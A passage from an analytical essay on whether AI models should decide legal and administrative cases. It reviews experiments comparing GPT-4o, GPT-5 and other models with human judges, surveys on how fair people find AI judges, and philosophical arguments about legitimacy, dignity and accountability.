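The High Court declared parts of the scheme unconstitutional in January 2025, including the rules that authorised the automated checks. In August 2026 the government's appeal was still awaiting a hearing. An economic think tank and a campaign group brought the case and could challenge the rules for everybody at once, while an individual applicant would have gained little from suing over 370 rand.

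Deputat worries about the opposite problem, that losing parties will abuse a right to challenge decisions made with AI. She explores safeguards that vary with the value and complexity of the dispute, and suggests that the usual three levels of civil courts may need reform. Her concern is reasonable for well-funded companies, which can use appeals to delay payment, but much weaker for people on benefits. A fee or strict filter that deterred a few frivolous appeals could easily deter a larger number of the 400 people with good ones.

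Some reforms would help without a large increase in appeals. An agency could let people object by phone or in person, suspend a demand for repayment until someone has reviewed it, or send every refusal with a one-page explanation of the facts behind it. It could also have staff re-examine a random sample of decisions, which would find errors in the cases of people who never complain.

### When a different model might review better

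The reviewing model in the example does badly because it repeats the first model's errors. A different model would repeat fewer of them, but switching developers may help less than hoped. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, much more often than chance would produce. Models from the same developer tended to share errors, as did larger and more accurate models from different developers. The test questions were not legal disputes, and a reviewer does less harm if it sees the first answer's weaknesses than if it answers from scratch.

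In the example, a second model would do at least as well as the human reviewer if it repeated 20% of the errors or fewer. That seems most achievable when the mistake is visible in the file, such as a miscalculated deadline, a payment counted twice, the use of a repealed rule or an overlooked document. People tire of such checks and may defer to a colleague or a computer. A person would probably do better when the file itself is wrong. If a database wrongly lists someone as employed, every model that relies on it will repeat the error, and so will a human reviewer who only rereads the database. But a reviewer who phones the applicant may discover the truth.

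The greatest advantage of a second model is that it can review decisions nobody has appealed. Suppose it re-examines all 100,000 decisions, catches only 30% of the errors, and wrongly questions 5% of the correct decisions. It would flag 6,000 cases, of which 1,200 were wrong. If human reviewers examined all 6,000 and again corrected 80% of the errors, they would fix 960, three times as many as through appeals alone. The agency would also have to pay them to read more than twice as many files.

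A check by a second model could not replace the court that Article 6 requires, unless that model were itself a tribunal. It could make the court's work easier by removing obvious mistakes first, provided that nobody had to wait for it before going to court.

Recurring errors also have an advantage over isolated human mistakes, because a single successful appeal can expose thousands of them. If most of the 4,000 wrong decisions came from treating loans as income, the first person to win on that point would have identified the fault behind most of them. But someone has to be obliged to act on that finding. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated calculation, which spread annual income evenly across the year, to claim that welfare recipients owed money. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that this calculation alone could not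 prove a debt. The government did not appeal, which would have risked setting a precedent, and kept sending demands to other people until 2019.

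## How well models decide cases and how people regard them

Appeals correct so few mistakes that most people depend on the first decision being right. Researchers have compared models with judges by giving both the same invented cases and changing one detail at a time. Real judgments are harder to use because a model's training data may include the case and its outcome, and because lawyers often disagree about the right outcome.

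### The war crimes appeal

In the *Judge AI* experiment, sympathy for the defendant influenced US federal judges but not a GPT model. The experiment is based on the real case of Momčilo Perišić, head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, who had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked civilians. A UN tribunal convicted him of aiding their crimes, then acquitted him on appeal because prosecutors had not proved that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

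Spamann and Klöhn replaced Perišić with one of two invented commanders, either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. They also gave each judge one of two real precedents. Only one precedent required proof of specific direction, which favoured acquittal.

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the independent researcher Shivam Saran put this appeal to GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four combinations. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was the unrepentant Serb, all the judges upheld the conviction, as did GPT-4o in 24 of 25 runs. With the same precedent and the remorseful Croat as defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40% of the judges did. The judges' percentages are rough because there were so few judges. Oddly, the judges upheld the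 Croat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured acquittal than when it favoured conviction.

*Formalists* think judges should simply apply the rules, while *legal realists* argue that judges also respond to policy, morality and the people in front of them. Posner and Saran tried and failed to make GPT-4o more of a realist. When they told it that real judges take sympathy into account, sympathy still did not affect its decisions. When they told it to take a legal realist approach, it still upheld the conviction and used policy arguments to defend the precedent.

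Posner and Saran then ran the appeal on newer models, and in twelve of fourteen further tests the results were closer to law students' than to judges'. But among the models that could read the whole file, the defendant's character made a difference in half of the tests, and in one of those the sympathetic defendant did worse. They suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it had worked partly from summaries. This seems unlikely, since they report that those details appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Models probably differ in how much sympathy affects them, so a court would have to test the one it planned to use.

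Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like a student and nobody wants students as judges. Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes. The inference is weak because students would make poor judges largely for reasons the experiment didn't test: they have never run a trial, assessed a witness or managed two hostile lawyers. At the narrow task of applying a precedent, students may do better than busy judges who have an hour to spare and no clerk.

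### The car accident

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary problem, which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger is severely injured in a crash and sues the friend who was driving. Her pain, disfigurement and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the choice of law is worth half a million dollars. In one version the crash happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, and the other version reversed the states.

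The correct choice of law depended on where the court sat. Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. For South Dakota, Klerman and Spamann counted the law of the friends' shared home state as correct, because the state's Supreme Court had favoured that choice in two earlier cases. They also varied which of the friends seemed more sympathetic, but this had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5.

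GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and 52% of the judges did. The judges gave the expected answer much more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

| Court | Answer counted as correct | Judges | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Law of the place of the accident | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100% | 0% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Law of the shared home state | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100% | 100% |
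| Both | | 32 of 61 (52%) | 100% | 50% |

Most of the judges therefore applied a standard that may not have had a single right answer. The legal text behind it lists several factors, including where the injury happened, and describes the shared home state only as "likely" to have the most significant relationship. Posner and Saran doubt that a South Dakota judge who chose the other state was necessarily wrong. The comparison under the Wyoming rule, 77% against 100%, is fairer to the judges, but it includes only thirteen of them.

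But discretion does not explain all of the judges' departures. The driver had moved to another state after the crash, and 14 of the 26 South Dakota judges who gave the unexpected answer reasoned that the friends lived in different states. The legal test is where they lived when the accident happened, so this was a plain mistake. GPT-4o often made the same mistake in an earlier version of the study, but GPT-5 did not.

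Other judges may have disliked the cap. The judges applied it in 31% of cases, although the expected answers required it in 46%. Two judges avoided the cap by invoking a public policy exception to the Wyoming rule. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Supreme Court of Kansas struck the cap down because it violated the right to a jury trial. Some of the judges' "errors" therefore gave the passenger what Kansas would soon have allowed her. This makes the percentage of expected answers an imperfect measure of good judging, although it does not excuse a Wyoming judge who ignores a clear rule.

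GPT-5's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because its 200 correct decisions were 25 repetitions of eight versions of one problem. The score shows that GPT-5 could solve this problem reliably, but not how often it would make mistakes across the law. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and o4-mini 79%. GPT-4.1 chose the home state's law every time, whichever rule applied. A Wyoming court that relied on it would have got all of these cases wrong, while litigants before human judges would have had a good chance of being assigned one who applied the rule.

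### Rules against justice

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments, comprising about 50,000 decisions, on cases where a clear rule leads to an unfair result. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the rule against the fairness of the result. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Prompts about sympathy, or a request to predict what judges would do, made the models somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

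This gives great power to whoever writes the model's instructions. A judge can decide that one tenant who filed a day late had a good excuse and that another did not. A ministry that told a model to "apply the law" might in effect decide both cases, and thousands like them, in advance. A court could instead tell the model to consider both the rule and the fairness of the result, but it would have to test whether the model did so.

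Rigidity is probably not built into all language models. *Judge AI* attributes it to training on the official account of judging, in which judges merely apply rules. But *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some models, like people, responded to a rule's purpose as well as its wording. If a park bans vehicles, for example, someone who considers the purpose of the ban might let an ambulance in. Recognising a rule's purpose is easier, though, than deciding when an injustice is bad enough to justify departing from the rule.

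Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. Models may be less consistent in close disputes. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which of two parties should win in hypothetical disputes. Some models answered as many as half of the questions inconsistently when asked them again. Those models are old, but a court should still run a close case through a model several times before treating its answer as settled.

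### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments required anyone to find out what had happened. The judges in the war crimes appeal worked from agreed facts, and in the car accident case an earlier judge had already decided the facts. But many of the cases in which the European Court of Human Rights found a trial or review unfair, such as those of Cutean and Tsfayo, depended on whether somebody was telling the truth. GPT-5's score is therefore not evidence that it could have judged whether Tsfayo's explanation for claiming late was true.

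Long case files are less of a problem for models than they used to be. The trial judgments in the war crimes experiment averaged about 164,000 words, too many for GPT-4o to read alongside everything else, but Gemini 3 Pro read the whole file. The material was much tidier than a real case file, though, because no documents had been left out and the experimenters had written the briefs for both sides. In real litigation, lawyers would soon learn which arguments and phrases work best on a particular model. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) raises the related problem of how to stop parties who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage over those who don't.

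Tests on real cases avoid some of these problems, but they usually measure how well a model predicts decisions rather than how well it makes them. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every case argued before the US Supreme Court in its 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy about individual justices came from the justices' usual ideological alignment. They also predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. A model that correctly predicted every vote from ideology could still be a poor judge, because a judge is supposed to decide on the law and not on what colleagues usually prefer.

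Bail is one of the few areas where researchers can check real decisions against later events. *Judge AI* describes a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of decisions in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model, not a language model, predicted that risk better than the judges did. By the researchers' estimate, using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of such research, adds that even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, which suggests that inconsistency was part of the judges' problem. However, bail decisions in New York were unusual because they depended on a single factual prediction. Later events can't show whether a contract was unfair or a parent should have custody.

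The evidence therefore favours models on one important task, applying clear law to settled facts, but there is little evidence about the rest of a judge's work. It is already dated, because none of these studies tested the models released in the second half of 2026. Newer models may well do better on close disputes, but improving them will not settle what the right answer is when a rule conflicts with fairness.

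### Whether people think AI judges are fair

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran the best-known early experiments on how people regard AI judges, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Participants read about a consumer seeking a refund for a damaged camera, a defendant seeking bail, or a defendant awaiting sentencing for manslaughter. The consumer or defendant lost in the main scenarios, according to the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023). Participants considered the procedure less fair when the judge was an AI. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing, and when its decision was easier to understand.

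Chen and colleagues found that the gap between how people regard human and machine judges came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from the chance to speak. If so, many people prefer a human judge partly because they expect a better decision. Evidence that a model decides better might change their minds, but it would not persuade someone who thinks only a person may judge another person.

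Some of the same researchers later tested whether adding a human reviewer would make algorithmic decisions seem fairer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the reviewer closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In an experiment with 264 participants, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people regarded joint decisions much like human ones and rated AI decisions as less fair.

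Giving reasons can have a similar effect. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany refusal letters from public authorities. The letters turned down an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual nursery place, and a student's application for a master's degree. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons, people rated the human decisions more than half a point fairer than the automated ones on a seven-point scale. When the letter explained why that particular applicant had failed, the difference fell to about 0.2 points.

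According to their estimates, people rated an automated refusal with a specific explanation about 0.6 points fairer than a human refusal with none. At least for these administrative decisions, a specific explanation mattered more than who had decided. But a statement that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations" also raised ratings by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points, although it gave the applicant no information about the case.

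People's acceptance of AI also depends on the type of dispute. Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, asked 1,384 people in Japan whether AI or a human should decide each of 46 disputes, on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely human), with a midpoint of 2.5. The average was 2.46 for a collision after drivers ran a red light, 2.54 for an online purchase that never arrived, 3.03 for violence towards a child and 3.06 for a divorce. Each description was only a sentence long, so participants were probably reacting to the general type of dispute. In a second study with 596 people, the best predictor of whether someone accepted AI was what they expected AI to be able to do.

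Barysė and Sarel found that people generally considered algorithms fairer for gathering information in a case than for analysing it, choosing the decision or carrying it out. This roughly matches court guidance that lets judges use AI for research but not for deciding.

Not everyone prefers a human decision-maker. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study in which people were generally averse to AI judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did. In a Dutch experiment with 958 people, cited in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, participants rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts' decisions in some important judicial matters. People who have reason to distrust human judges may find a machine less threatening, but these studies do not establish that this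 explains the responses.

The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. A tenant who has just lost her home because of a model's decision may react very differently from someone answering a questionnaire about an invented tenant. But a litigant tired of waiting for a judge may welcome a quick decision from any competent decision-maker. Researchers could test this in a pilot scheme by surveying both winners and losers before and after they learn the result.

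### Acceptance and legitimacy

Researchers often call what these surveys measure "legitimacy". In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, for example, participants rated on a five-point scale how legitimate they believed a judge's decision-making process was. Such ratings are a reasonable measure of perceived legitimacy, but they cannot establish whether the judge had the right to decide.

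The experiments show that a procedure can easily win approval without being good. In an earlier version of the hybrid-court study, a brief human review satisfied participants as well as a thorough one did, according to a summary by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025). Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. A government could therefore win public approval without giving the losing party a better hearing, either by hiring people to sign a model's decisions without reading the files or by adding a sentence about applicable regulations to every refusal.

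Average approval ratings can also hide the objections of the people most affected. If a human reviewer reassures white participants more than Black liberals, a court that cites its overall approval rating has not answered the concerns of Black liberals, which may be well founded.

Distrust is equally weak evidence against a court's authority. A court that acquits a hated defendant for lack of evidence may lose public support, but it still has the right to acquit. People may also distrust a model because they believe it makes more mistakes than a judge, which may be false for some tasks. Suspicion of machines alone would not show a lack of impartiality under the objective test, which requires facts that justify the doubt.

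Governments still have good practical reasons to take distrust seriously. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia note that earlier research found people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair. If losing parties ignored a machine court's orders, the government would need more bailiffs to enforce them, and paying those bailiffs would use up some of the money saved on judges.

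## Whether legitimacy depends on who decides

Suppose the public no longer distrusted machine courts. Suppose also that a human court and a court run by a model heard the same cases and gave every litigant the same result, with the same reasons, word for word. A tenant whom the model evicts would have lost her home before the human judge too. Has she lost anything else by going before the model?

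If she has lost something, decision quality can't explain the loss, because it is the same in both courts. Opinion polls can't identify the loss either. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) criticise theorists who confuse public acceptance of automated decisions with the entitlement to make them.

Fair trial law already restricts who can decide a case, but Ástráðsson v. Iceland shows only that judges must be lawfully appointed, and a legislature might be able to make an AI model's appointment lawful.

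### The quality view

On the quality view, procedures matter because they reliably produce good decisions, so the tenant has lost nothing. But if a third court drew its results from a hat and happened to match the other two, she could still object on this view, because that court would probably get the next case wrong.

The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a similar idea about authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgment. A sufficiently accurate model could meet that condition. But Raz added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. A political community might likewise consider it more important to decide its court cases itself than to have them decided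 correctly.

The closest legal version of the quality view is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a US Supreme Court case about disability benefits. An agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and stopped his payments before he could have an oral hearing. According to the dissent, the family lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed. The majority held that the Constitution did not require an earlier hearing. It weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

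Roughly, a safeguard is worth requiring if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose a hearing would cut the risk of a wrong decision from 5% to 3%, and a wrong decision does $10,000 of harm. The hearing is then worth $200 per case, and the state need not provide it if it costs $300. The Court did not do this calculation, and the figures would have been hard to agree on. The agency's reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases one counted.

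By the same reasoning, a human judge who never changes an outcome has no value. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticized the Supreme Court in 1976 for treating accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. In *Medina v. California* (1992), the Court declined to apply the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test to state rules of criminal procedure, so the test offers little support for letting a machine convict people.

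### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to reason about each individual, and harmful effects on society. He finds that none justifies a general right, and he usually prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

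Huq argues that adding a human can make decisions worse. He treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory instead of binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences increased sharply, and in some places almost doubled. He also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them.

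Huq applies this to Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official discovered the mistake. Access to such an official could help others in her position, but people whom the system had rightly refused would ask for review too. The reviewer would believe some of them, at the expense of others who needed the help. Huq expects wealth and education to predict who asks for review.

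Huq limits his argument to decisions that governments make in large numbers and can base on past data, such as welfare and bail. This excludes many matters that courts now settle at trial. Language models can handle far more of those matters than the predictive tools of 2020 could, but Huq did not defend letting machines decide them. He admits in a footnote that he can't fully answer the view that a state's legitimacy depends on people taking part personally in legal processes, because he offers no theory of legitimacy, and says only that he doesn't find the view compelling. His article is therefore much stronger on whether human review improves decisions than on whether the tenant has lost anything when it doesn't.

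### Volokh's test for AI judges

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would evaluate AI judges by their output and ignore how they produce it. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human performers complete the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing whose it is. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. The panel would grade opinions on questions of law by how persuasive they are, but Volokh would test fact-finding differently.

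Under his proposal, an AI assistant could eventually decide cases itself if judges regularly adopted the opinions it drafted. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes him as finding it hard to justify preferring human judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

But persuasiveness is a risky standard. A panel that reads only the opinion can't tell that it omits an important email, or that the defendant's dialect influenced the result. Volokh's AI judge would write the best argument for each side and choose the more persuasive one, so it would favour convincing arguments even when they are wrong. Judges might also adopt an assistant's drafts out of automation bias, and the assistant would then be promoted because they were careless.

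In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that an AI system would be inadequate even if its decisions perfectly matched a good judge's. It predicts what a judge would do from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not from the kind of rationale that a valid judicial decision needs. If he is right, the tenant has lost something real, because the reasons she received did not produce the model's decision to evict her. But experiments on whether models' stated reasons reflect how they reach their answers have had more mixed results than his argument implies, and judges' stated reasons can be incomplete too.

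In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) questions whether we know what a better decision is. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that she should enforce a lease strictly and evict the tenant, and 40% likely that she should protect the tenant from a grossly unfair term. Wrongly sparing the tenant would be a small mistake, and wrongly evicting her would be ten times as bad. The expected harm is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for sparing her and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for evicting her, so the judge might sensibly spare her. A machine whose designers had built in the more likely view would evict the tenant every time.

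Cox thinks fixing a machine's objective in advance can prevent it from weighing this kind of uncertainty. She also thinks judges who weigh it generally don't explain this in their opinions, so humans have less of an advantage in giving reasons than their defenders suppose. Her objection to machines applies less clearly to a language model, which a court could instruct to consider several views and what is at stake on each, though somebody would still have to decide how much weight each view deserves.

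### Dignity

In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley argues for a "thicker" reading of Article 6 based on human dignity. She holds that courts should interpret the article in the light of dignity, that dignity includes protection from dehumanisation, and that a machine court might dehumanise people by not hearing them or by denying them human judgment and empathy. She therefore concludes that human judges should remain at the core of the judicial process.

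The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a fuller account of how hearings relate to dignity, though he developed it for human courts. He understands dignity as a high rank that societies once reserved for nobles and now give to everyone. Courts respect that rank by listening to people explain their own actions. Deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house is different, because neither has a point of view to consider.

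This argument rules out a model only if listening, in the relevant sense, requires a person. The model's reasons answered everything the tenant said, and a better argument from her could have changed the result, so the model listened if that is all listening means. But if listening means understanding what losing a home would be like for her, she has probably lost something, because nobody has shown that models understand anything in that way.

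Huq replies that human decision-makers often treat people with less dignity than machines do. A hurried official may dislike a stranger or air their failings in public, while a machine is impersonal. He suspects that the demand for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". This is convincing for some decisions. Someone who has to describe incontinence to claim a disability benefit might well prefer to tell a machine.

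The claim that legitimacy doesn't depend on who decides is less convincing for criminal convictions. The philosopher Antony Duff sees a criminal trial as calling a citizen to answer to fellow citizens for a public wrong. On his view, a conviction both establishes a fact and condemns the defendant, and whoever condemns needs the standing to do so. A model might correctly identify a burglar and still lack that standing, because it isn't a fellow citizen.

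Empathy is a weaker basis for the argument. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, thinks AI cannot empathise with people's aspirations and failings, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. But judges don't empathise with everyone equally, as the war crimes experiment showed, and an unsympathetic defendant has the same right as anyone else to have the law applied accurately.

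### Someone who can be blamed

Another argument is that when a court seriously harms someone, there should be a person who made that decision, can defend it and has to live with it. A model can't feel remorse or lose its reputation. In *AI is showing up in court cases*, republished by ArcaMax, Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University, applies a similar idea to juries and sees a verdict as a sign that citizens are willing to be accountable for punishing somebody.

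The best objection is that the law rarely holds judges liable for their mistakes. If a wrongly convicted man can't sue the judge or make the jurors explain their verdict, it may seem to matter little that the people who decided his case are human.

But people can be answerable for a decision without being legally liable for it. A judge has to announce the sentence in front of the defendant and may remember it for years. If a model made the decision, the minister could blame how the developer trained it, and the developer could blame the instructions the court gave it. Both could truthfully say that they had never considered this defendant's case.

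When an error affects thousands of people, whoever runs the system should usually answer for it. In 2023, the royal commission on Australia's Robodebt scheme criticised ministers and senior officials. Blaming the staff who sent the letters would have missed the people who chose the faulty calculation. Green warns that adding a human signature to each decision can make this problem worse by giving the public the wrong person to blame.

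The need for someone to blame is therefore a reason to have a human decide mainly when the decision condemns or confines a particular person. For a benefits calculation, it is more useful to have a named official who is responsible for the system and can be dismissed.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people in a democracy should be judged by those who could face a similar judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour of drunk driving lives under the same law and might one day face the same charge. For this reason, they regard judgment as a form of self-rule, and they suggest that a legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

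*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, a later article by Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), defends keeping certain kinds of judgment human even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense". Their argument doesn't assume that people judge more accurately than machines.

The role-reversal premise fits jurors better than judges. An immigration judge who is a citizen can't be deported, and a judge with a secure salary will probably never need housing benefit. A strict requirement of role reversal would disqualify both from many of their cases. A looser version would require only that judges can imagine being in the other person's position, which is again an argument about empathy.

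Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, gives a more general reply. He accepts that role reversal is necessary as long as people judge one another, but says that it serves further purposes, which a system of AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the purpose is to prevent judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, a state could make the same model decide cases against ministers, legislators and the model's developers. This would address the practical concern but would not satisfy someone who values self-rule for its own sake.

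Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also argue that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Huq points out that nobody is entitled to mercy, which makes it a poor basis for an individual right. A community could still have good reason to keep an institution that can show mercy. Mercy seems to require someone who could rightly punish and chooses not to. A model could give lenient sentences, but if a ministry instructed it to spare 3% of offenders, that would be a sentencing policy rather than mercy.

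The person who shows mercy doesn't have to be the trial judge. Presidents and monarchs grant pardons, so a state could preserve mercy by giving a person the power to reduce any sentence a model imposed. But people might stop using that power, because after a generation of consistent machine sentences a pardon could look like favouritism. Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, predict that AI adjudication will encourage a move from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, towards "codified justice".

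### Public authority

The tenant's town may have lost control of its courts even if she has lost nothing as an individual. Lazar (2022) comes closest to this concern in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, arguing that good results alone can't justify the power to govern. The right people must also hold that power and use it through proper procedures. Otherwise, Lazar argues, it threatens individual liberty, equality between citizens and a community's ability to govern itself.

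Lazar adds a publicity requirement, which is that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether those in power are governing them legitimately. He therefore thinks that governments and companies owe explanations to the whole community, not only to the person whose case they decided. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano makes the related argument that people have an interest in being able to see that their institutions treat them as equals, because everyone's judgment about other people's interests is fallible and biased.

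Lazar's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that US courts have used in bail decisions. Before such tools existed, no individual could influence bail decisions across many parts of the country without going through legislatures or courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. A model that decided cases would give its developer even more power.

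This is a strong argument against secret or privately controlled models, but it doesn't require a human judge. Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2026) imagines a new democracy in which elected legislators write the laws and a state-sponsored model called Judge.AI applies them. The model also gives advisory opinions, which few human courts do, so people could learn how the court would rule before they signed a contract. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly argues that moving government agencies' adjudication into one or a few specialised systems would allow more rigorous testing and correction than a human workforce does.

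Kieffaber's republic would still depend on whoever trained Judge.AI, because no statute can fully specify how it should be interpreted. Citizens would need to know who could change the model and how it performed on independent tests, and their representatives would need the power to withdraw it. Then the model's authority could be at least as public as that of a judge whose appointment few people noticed.

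Public control can also lead to worse decisions. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes and, under community pressure, went back to human judgment, which found far fewer. On the quality view, this was a mistake. Lazar's argument gives some reason to think the city had the right to make that mistake, though this would not help a family whose defective pipes stayed in the ground.

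Someone who accepts Lazar's argument would therefore consider more than who has the final say in each decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the EU's right to a human decision has secured neither accuracy nor dignity. He wants legal mechanisms that foster human agency more broadly, which he thinks humans in the loop can't do alone.

### Cases that change the law

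Eric Alston and William Lehr offer a reason for keeping human judges that they think will hold however much AI advances. The abstract of their paper, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), identifies three kinds of hard case. In the first, social or technological change has produced facts that were not foreseen when the law was made. In the second, the facts are settled but the legal standard is too imprecise to determine who should win. The third involves competing interests that have no common measure, such as privacy and press freedom.

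Alston and Lehr argue that an algorithm can decide a case only if somebody has already fixed the values against which it weighs the evidence. In a hard case, the court has to settle those values. They would let AI help with routine matters and reduce bias, but leave the decisive judgment in hard cases to people.

The US Supreme Court faced a new problem in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's mobile phone company without a warrant, and older cases suggested that people have no right to privacy in records they share with a company. The Court ruled by five votes to four that the investigators had needed a warrant, and each of the four dissenting judges wrote a separate opinion.

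A current model could have written any of those opinions. It could probably also have proposed a rule that nobody had thought of, so the claim that models need fixed values to work is doubtful. In the example of the two courts, the model reaches the same new rule as the judges, for the same stated reasons. This doesn't undermine Alston and Lehr's other claim, that AI doesn't remove politics from hard cases but moves the political choice to the people who design and govern the system. In *Carpenter*, nine justices, nominated by presidents and confirmed by the Senate, disagreed in public. With a model, an engineer's choice of training examples might have settled the matter years earlier, before anyone realised there was a choice to make.

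Textualists think judges should apply the words of a law and leave changes to the legislature, so they would reply that judges should not be revising society's values either. Kieffaber argues that textualists should therefore welcome machine judges. But when a statute requires "reasonable" care, even a judge who only wants to apply it has to decide what is reasonable.

The practical problem is harder, because nobody labels the hard cases in advance. If a model sorted the cases, it would determine which values were open to debate. A court could reduce this risk by letting either party ask for a human judge on the ground that the case raised a new question. Some litigants would misuse this option, and others would not realise that their case qualified.

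### Four hard cases

Suppose the only available judge believes that Roma tenants usually lie, and a well-tested model shows no such prejudice. A Roma tenant has good reason to prefer the model, even for the sake of her dignity, because contempt from a human is worse than no human attention. It would not console her that the judge could in theory become a tenant too. But Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against arguing from human failings to machine decisions, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. The obvious first remedy for a prejudiced judge is a different judge, though the case for the model becomes much stronger if prejudice is common and litigants can rarely prove it.

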